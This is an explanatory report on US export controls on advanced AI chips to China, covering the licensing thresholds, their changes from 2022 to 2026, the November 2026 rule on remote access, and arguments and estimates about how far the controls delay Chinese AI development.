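# US export controls on AI chips: their effect on Chinese AI development and on the incentive to steal models

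## What the chip controls restrict and how they have changed

US export controls require a licence to send the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, to several dozen other countries, or to a company headquartered in China, wherever in the world it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. It has since tightened them, extended them worldwide, abandoned that extension, loosened them for some chips and, in November 2026, tightened them again.

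The official reasons for the controls are military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's use of civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that advanced AI models can help design and operate weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to train and run such models.

### Chips, training and weights

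An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work in an AI model. The Californian company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. Its H100 and H200 chips belong to its Hopper generation, and the next two generations are Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia's main American rival is AMD. Compute is the amount of calculation available to a developer, which depends on the number, speed and running time of its chips.

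Developers need compute for training and inference. In training, a program processes an enormous amount of text or other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The weights make up nearly all of the finished model. In inference, the developer runs the finished model to answer users. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, connected by fast links, for weeks or months. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, but it requires more compute as the number of users grows.

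Chips are easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Model weights can be copied in hours at almost no cost, methods spread through published papers, and engineers change employers. AI chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia and AMD both rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make their leading chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the specialised memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A licence rule that binds these few companies therefore covers most of the world's supply.

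US export controls can apply to chips made in Taiwan through the "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), published by the legal news site National Law Review, explains that a foreign chip covered by this rule remains covered after it is built into a foreign server.

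Controls on physical chips have weak points because a buyer can resell a chip and a user can rent access to one over the internet. Regulators wrote many of the later rules to try to address resale and rental.

### How BIS decides what needs a licence

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods. Advanced accelerators fall under entry 3A090 if they meet certain performance thresholds, and computers that contain them fall under entry 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination, the customer and the use.

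Before November 2026 the controls covered about 40 destination countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5 and which include China. Since November 2023 the rules have also depended on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, needs a licence just as its parent does. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, or inform an exporter directly that a particular product now needs a licence.

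A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, which may be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. The H200 needed a licence for export to China both before and after January 2026, when the government changed the chance of getting one.

### Total processing performance

The main threshold uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

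TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Most accelerators do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying the speed by the bit length gives roughly the same score in either format. BIS takes the chip's highest score in any format and ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many of the numbers.

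Since the October 2023 revision, the strictest part of entry 3A090 has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers slower chips, down to a TPP of 1,600, if their performance density is at least 5.92. BIS calculates performance density by dividing TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A lower band of the entry begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

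The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, plainly to fall just below the limits. It performs 148 trillion of these operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the threshold and only 32 points below the start of the lower band. Its silicon area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also just under the density limit.

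| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 8 |

TPP leaves out memory, which is its main weakness as a measure of usefulness. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new piece of text, so inference speed often depends on memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth. A chip can therefore be far below the threshold and poor for training but still work well for inference.

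### The changes from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS introduces licence requirements for advanced accelerators, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800, which fall outside the rule |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS closes that gap and extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad; most of it takes effect on 17 November |
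| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licence requirement, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence, which halts sales |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July to August 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
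| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS releases a rule on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia states that it no longer ships licensed Hopper chips to China |

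The 2022 rule had a gap because a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of BIS's thresholds, a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed between chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link speed of the A800 and H800 to 400 gigabytes per second but left their main calculating speed alone, so the H800 had the same TPP as the H100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed threshold with one for performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. BIS also created a "gray zone" for chips slightly below the new limits, in which exporters had to notify it before a sale.

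High-bandwidth memory, the subject of the December 2024 change, is the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. Chinese companies that design their own accelerators need it as much as Nvidia does. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the package aims to delay China's development of both advanced AI and an independent semiconductor industry. That is a much broader aim than denying finished chips to the military.

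The AI Diffusion Rule would have been the largest expansion of the controls. It sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close partners in the first, and set chip quotas for many of the rest. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS dropped the rule days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls on China stayed in force. BIS warned at the same time that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, the leading Chinese accelerators, risked breaking US rules. It also said it was a warning sign if a cloud company wanted chips to train models for Chinese customers, since the models might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. This guidance on cloud companies did not create a licence requirement, and the government did not replace the rule for eighteen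 months.

The government changed its policy on the H20 twice without changing any published threshold. The April 2025 notice relied on the chip's memory and link speeds, which TPP does not capture. By August, the government was allowing sales again in exchange for a share of the proceeds. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with a stable technical judgement about which chips are dangerous.

The H200 decision went further, since that chip is far above the threshold. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the new policy as following from the president's announcement. The text itself, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits admit the MI325X with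 almost nothing to spare and keep out Blackwell. An applicant also has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
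- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence to install H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, presumably because the US government wanted each shipment to pass through the United States first.

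### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy leading accelerators could still rent them. The 2023 rule applied to chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, which most of the industry took to mean chips that such a company bought or received. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that it appeared lawful for a Malaysian or Singaporean firm to own the chips and sell computing time to Chinese customers. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* links the growth of such data centres to the long gap after the Diffusion Rule.

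BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026 and gives 19 November as the publication date. The rule applied at once, with a comment period running until 19 January 2027.

Its central provision requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each, or about 333 of the faster B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of 750 H200s. BIS adds up the capacity of sites that work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading linked chips over several buildings. Small-scale rental is exempt from the new requirement. Computing used only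 for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, is also exempt if the parties file a report.

Exporters cannot easily claim ignorance. They must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership, and if the operator will not supply these records, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

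The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely points of diversion to China, to the countries where advanced chips need a licence whoever the buyer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments every month. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. Other provisions make it harder for chip designers in China and the five countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

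The rule faces two legal disputes. The first is over the words "for an entity", which BIS maintains have covered some rentals since 2023, for instance where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises firms that read the words more narrowly to disclose their violations. The second is over whether BIS had the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give itself power over such sales. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court.

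Disagreement within the government may also weaken enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. But Commerce will decide the licence applications, case by case.

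### Nvidia's halt and the bills in Congress

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the preceding quarter and gave no reason for stopping. The halt was Nvidia's decision, and as of early December 2026 the January policy still allowed case-by-case licences for the H200, so sales could resume without a new rule.

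The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that authorities can find out whether the chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 let Commerce choose the mechanism, which could be as limited as software location checks or periodic on-site audits, and gave it up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The blogger Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who expects an audit can move incriminating hardware beforehand. This seems right for audits on a predictable schedule, but the bill does not prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

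The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, also opposed the bill in March 2026, saying the technology was untested and perhaps infeasible (SIA (2026)). Nvidia has since weakened that argument. On 30 November it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Nvidia's own tool for verifying where their chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

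The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. Citing people familiar with the talks, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had on 3 December given the last approval its supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had yet to vote on this one. The bill was also to include two other measures. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would bar exports of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and its provisions against remote access could give BIS some of the statutory authority it may lack.

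## The argument that fewer chips mean slower AI development

The main argument for the chip controls is that Chinese developers with fewer accelerators will advance more slowly in AI, which gives the United States a longer lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made this case in a speech three weeks before BIS issued the first rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described computing as one of a few "force multipliers" for the rest of technology. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes the passage in which Sullivan said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

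The argument has four premises, and each could turn out to be false:

1. Progress in AI depends on compute. This would be false if extra compute stopped improving models, or if developers with far less of it regularly reached new capabilities first.
2. The controls reduce the compute that Chinese developers can get. This would be false if they would have had about the same amount without the controls.
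3. Nothing cheap replaces the missing compute. This would be false if better algorithms, or copying from American models, made up for it at little cost.
4. The time gained is worth the cost. This would be false if a lead of some months brought no lasting benefit, or if the United States lost more in sales and Chinese retaliation than it gained.

### Compute and its substitutes

The link between compute and capability has the best support of the four. Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who says concern about scaling laws drove the White House to impose the 2022 controls. Developers still spend as if the pattern holds. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, estimates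 that the American developer Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) recounts that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chip shipments and had never been money.

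The amount of compute the controls take away is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a China without them. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage in total AI compute at roughly ten to one. But in The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, attributes Chinese companies' shortage of compute to the export controls, the quality and supply of Chinese chips, and much less access to capital. The controls account for only part of the gap. Beijing is responsible for some of it too, because it has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

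The potential effect is still large. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This assumes Beijing would let the chips in.

Better algorithms are the substitute that critics mention most. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they may not close the gap. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

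p = f(i)

Money spent on training AI goes further every year, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less (the "access effect"), and a given budget produces a better model (the "performance effect"). Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Developers with the most compute benefit from the same improvements, so they can stay ahead while others reproduce their earlier results. They lose this advantage only where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute hardly helps.

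On this account, DeepSeek's cheap and capable models show that a once expensive level of performance had become affordable, but not that a developer can surpass the best existing models without a lot of compute. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, similarly says in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier".

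Distillation is a more direct substitute. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them, which saves some of the work of producing good training data. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported on 17 November that the spread of this practice in China could undercut the chip controls. Nine days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were already slowing two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot. Distillation was evidently useful to them, but it is an easy substitute only while the American companies fail to block it.

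### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

A chip shortage limits how large a model a developer can train. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites forecasts that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives an early indication of the effect. According to The Business Times, Moonshot prefers to rent its training compute abroad and expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or longer if it loses all of that access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip by about six months, to the middle of 2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but may not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These estimates come from anonymous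 sources, one of whom blamed Z.AI's delay partly on the safeguards against distillation.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that limits on rented compute mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He expects obstacles to distillation to affect post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks, and so to delay the smaller updates between flagships. Nick Patience of the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, also expects the largest training runs to be affected most. He says in VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng* that Chinese developers may already have enough compute at home for smaller models.

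A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to the largest training run it can carry out. CSIS estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million, but argued that China needed only to gather enough of them for one developer. It thought China could already match the largest American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and possibly keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. American sites have since grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of that of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could still concentrate its chips further, but that would leave fewer for other developers and their users.

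Experiments take more compute than most people assume. Before a final training run, developers try out many ideas at smaller scales and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research compute budgets went on the final runs for released models:

| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
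|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (Z.AI) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI's figures are for 2024, and the two Chinese companies' figures are for 12-month periods ending in 2025. A developer short of chips can protect its final training run by cutting experiments, but it then tests fewer ideas. This matters less to a follower, which can learn what works from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of rival models. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

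Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also use a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will eventually spend 20 per cent of its compute on synthetic data and 35 per cent on research experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Synthetic data is training material that a model writes. Both require a model to produce enormous amounts of text, which is inference, so even a chip like the H20 is useful for them. Distillation also helps, because the American company's chips generate the training data.

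Finally, a shortage limits how many users a developer can serve and how many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) it can run. DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, probably because it had too few chips to meet demand, according to AI Frontiers. Yet the same article mentions reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips stood idle, many of them in badly managed data centres, so part of the shortage may be a problem of distribution. Chinese chips can also do some of this work. They already handle many inference tasks, says Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

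One delay can also lead to another. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. A developer that misses a release may be unable to pay for the next one. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by contrast, have other income and large stocks of Nvidia chips.

### Four aims that people confuse

Advocates and critics often disagree about whether the controls work because they have different aims in mind.

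| Aim | What success would look like |
|---|---|
| Stop a rival | Chinese developers never reach a given capability |
| Delay it | They reach the capability later than they would have without the controls |
| Raise its costs | They pay more in money, electricity and engineering for the same model |
| Limit its scale | They build the model on time but can serve fewer users or run fewer agents |

Hardly any advocates now claim that the controls can stop China. In *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, wants the controls to "raise costs, slow timelines, and limit capability". CSIS likewise rejects the idea of a perfect embargo and wants to make competition so expensive that improvised clusters of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips no longer suffice.

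Critics tend to cite evidence that the controls have not slowed Chinese AI development. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the controls are meant to slow China down, then points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a highly competitive model. But with more chips, DeepSeek might have released it sooner or released a better one. AI Frontiers also goes further than its evidence when it concludes from closely matched benchmark scores that the controls "have not seriously slowed" Chinese models. The scores could be close even if the controls caused a real delay, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up or taken the lead.

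Some advocates of the controls hold a view that almost any evidence would confirm. FDD argues that the black market for chips proves that the controls are working. High smuggling prices do show that chips are scarce. But if the controls count as successful whether few chips are smuggled or many, no evidence about smuggling could show that they had failed. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead is also hard to test, because it sets no figure to check.

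### How long a delay to expect

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that a Chinese developer has compute C today, and that without the controls this would grow by a factor of g every year, to C × gᵗ after t years. The controls divide the amount by r, which leaves C × gᵗ / r. The developer reaches any given level of compute d years late, where d is the time that growth needs to make up the factor r. So gᵈ = r, and therefore:

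d = ln r / ln g

If the controls cut compute to a fifth and compute grows fivefold a year, the delay is one year. If better algorithms also let developers do three times as much with the same compute each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to ln 5 / ln 15, or about 0.6 years.

| Cut in compute (r) | Growth of 3 a year | Growth of 5 a year | Growth of 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
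| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

Compute alone plausibly grows by a factor of three to five a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1 for the compute used to train notable models, and Epoch AI finds that spending on compute grows by a factor of four a year at Anthropic and three at OpenAI.

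The value of r is easy to exaggerate because it covers only the part of the compute gap that the controls caused. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China and would have had three times as much without the controls. Then r is 10 / 3, or about 3.3, and the delay is nine months at fivefold annual growth in compute, or just over five months at fifteenfold effective growth, which includes improvement in algorithms. At that effective growth, the formula gives Moonshot's reported delay of about six months if compute is cut almost fourfold.

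The formula assumes a constant cut, but the cut may grow. David Feith writes on the Hudson Institute's website that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If the controls reduced the annual growth of Chinese compute from a factor of five to a factor of four, the delay would get longer every year. China would reach the compute it would otherwise have had in three years almost six months late, and the compute it would have had in six years almost a year late. The cut could also shrink if Chinese chips improve quickly.

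Training compute does not grow steadily. OpenAI used to increase it about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5 as an exception. Slower growth makes the delay longer, so if compute only doubled each year, a developer would need 2.3 years to make up a fivefold cut. However, AI would presumably also improve more slowly in the United States, so each year of lead would be a smaller advantage.

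The estimate of 0.6 years also assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some help more when developers have more compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most of the other improvements they tested gave the same small benefit at every scale. By extrapolation, they attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more as compute grows. If this were true of all algorithmic progress, a developer with a fifth of the compute would also get only a third of the benefit from new algorithms. Its effective compute would be 15 times lower, and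 if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the delay would again be a full year. This is a long extrapolation, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than a current flagship model.

Developers can also shorten the delay by letting a training run go on for longer or by moving chips from experiments to the final run. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI in 2024 could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting the rest of its research compute by about a tenth. Distillation shortens the delay further. The formula is therefore most useful for checking extreme claims, such as that the controls secure a permanent American lead or that they have no effect. For a two- to tenfold cut, it gives a delay of a few months to about two years.

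### Whether a temporary lead matters

CSIS says the stake is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It reports that strategic planners think the first country to build one will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". If they are right, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but only if the leading country turned it into a permanent advantage before its rival built a similar system. CSIS does not explain how a country would do that.

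Brookings drew the opposite conclusion in February 2026. It used a framework from an article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, in which chip policy depends largely on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks) or reach a plateau. Brookings argued that AI had reached a plateau, because larger models were bringing only modest improvements and the leading ones were becoming hard for customers to tell apart. In that case, strict controls would achieve little, and American companies would lose the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers.

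Both factual claims now look weaker. By November 2026 two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The claim that models have become commodities also fits poorly with forecasts of a wider gap between the two countries. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. AI has kept improving since February, but that does not establish that superintelligence is near. Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

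The case for the controls does not depend entirely on superintelligence. BIS justified them by citing the use of AI in weapons and surveillance, where a modest advantage could matter. Pilz and colleagues describe more general conditions in which a temporary lead is valuable. In direct competition, such as financial trading, the developer of the best model may take most of the gains even if its model is only slightly better. A leader can also use the time to prepare defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that preparing defences may not work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. The time available is also short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

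Other critics reject the idea of a race. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that there is no finish line. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that countries gain power more by using a technology across their economies than by inventing it first. China's government may see it that way too. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The industry analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the gap between the two countries' best models could last for quite some time, but that China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable.

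This weakens the case for slowing China's largest training runs. Chips would still matter, because widespread use of AI requires a lot of inference. If Ding is right, the controls matter mainly through their effect on how many users and agents Chinese companies can serve, and that effect depends mostly on whether Chinese chips are good enough for inference.

The controls also have drawbacks, including lost sales. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. Lifting the controls would probably bring in much less while Beijing favours its own chipmakers. Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter before it halted shipments, an annual rate of about a fifth of Huang's figure. Asia Society's *America's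 Technology Siege Is Working* lists other drawbacks that critics cite, including Chinese restrictions on rare earths, less money for American chip research and faster progress towards Chinese self-sufficiency, but it rejects their conclusion that the controls have backfired. On self-sufficiency, FDD replies that China has subsidised its chip industry through a national fund since 2014, long before the controls. Nobody has measured the drawbacks and the value of the delay in a common unit, so judgements about whether the controls are worthwhile depend heavily on how much someone expects from AI in the next few years.

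Chatham House raises a different objection, that chips are no longer a chokepoint for AI. It gives three reasons: smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and success depends more and more on getting AI into wide use. The point about algorithms is the weakest, since developers with more compute can use the same algorithms and may gain more from them. Reported delays at Moonshot and Z.AI also suggest that chips were still a bottleneck in November 2026, seven months after Chatham House published its article.

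Chatham House's proposed alternative still relies largely on compute. It wants several layers of control, including compute thresholds that affect who can train powerful models, checks on who uses leading systems through the cloud, and limits on the queries users can run. It argues that evading all of these at once would be much harder than evading one or two. That is a good argument for adding controls on cloud access and distillation to those on chips, as the US government and American developers had begun to do by the end of 2026.

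## How much advanced computing power still reaches Chinese developers

The case for the controls depends on them reducing the compute available to Chinese developers. Testing this means counting the foreign accelerators these developers can use, wherever the chips are. A B200 in Malaysia that trains a model for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, counts as much as one in Shanghai. Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's are a separate source of compute.

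Chinese developers get foreign computing power through licensed sales, smuggling and offshore compute (chips in a third country that a Chinese company rents and uses remotely). The evidence is best for licensed sales, because governments and sellers keep records of them. Estimates of smuggling are extrapolated from known cases. For offshore compute, trade statistics show how many chips arrive in a country but not who uses them.

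Researchers often convert different chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the conversion as dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so it counts as one. An H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory, so it understates the H20's value for inference.

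### Licensed sales

Chips designed to fall below the thresholds made up most of the legal supply in the early years. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million processors to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. The H20 probably accounted for most of these deliveries, since the H800 had needed a licence from November 2023. A million H20s have only about the calculating speed of 150,000 H100s. Nvidia also sells China two weaker chips, the L20 and L2, but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that sales of these had been fairly small.

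The H200 could have changed this, because each one calculates as fast as six or seven H20s, but the published figures for 2026 seem inconsistent. The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported by Reuters. US officials said in April and July 2026 that Chinese companies had bought or received few H200s, if any. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

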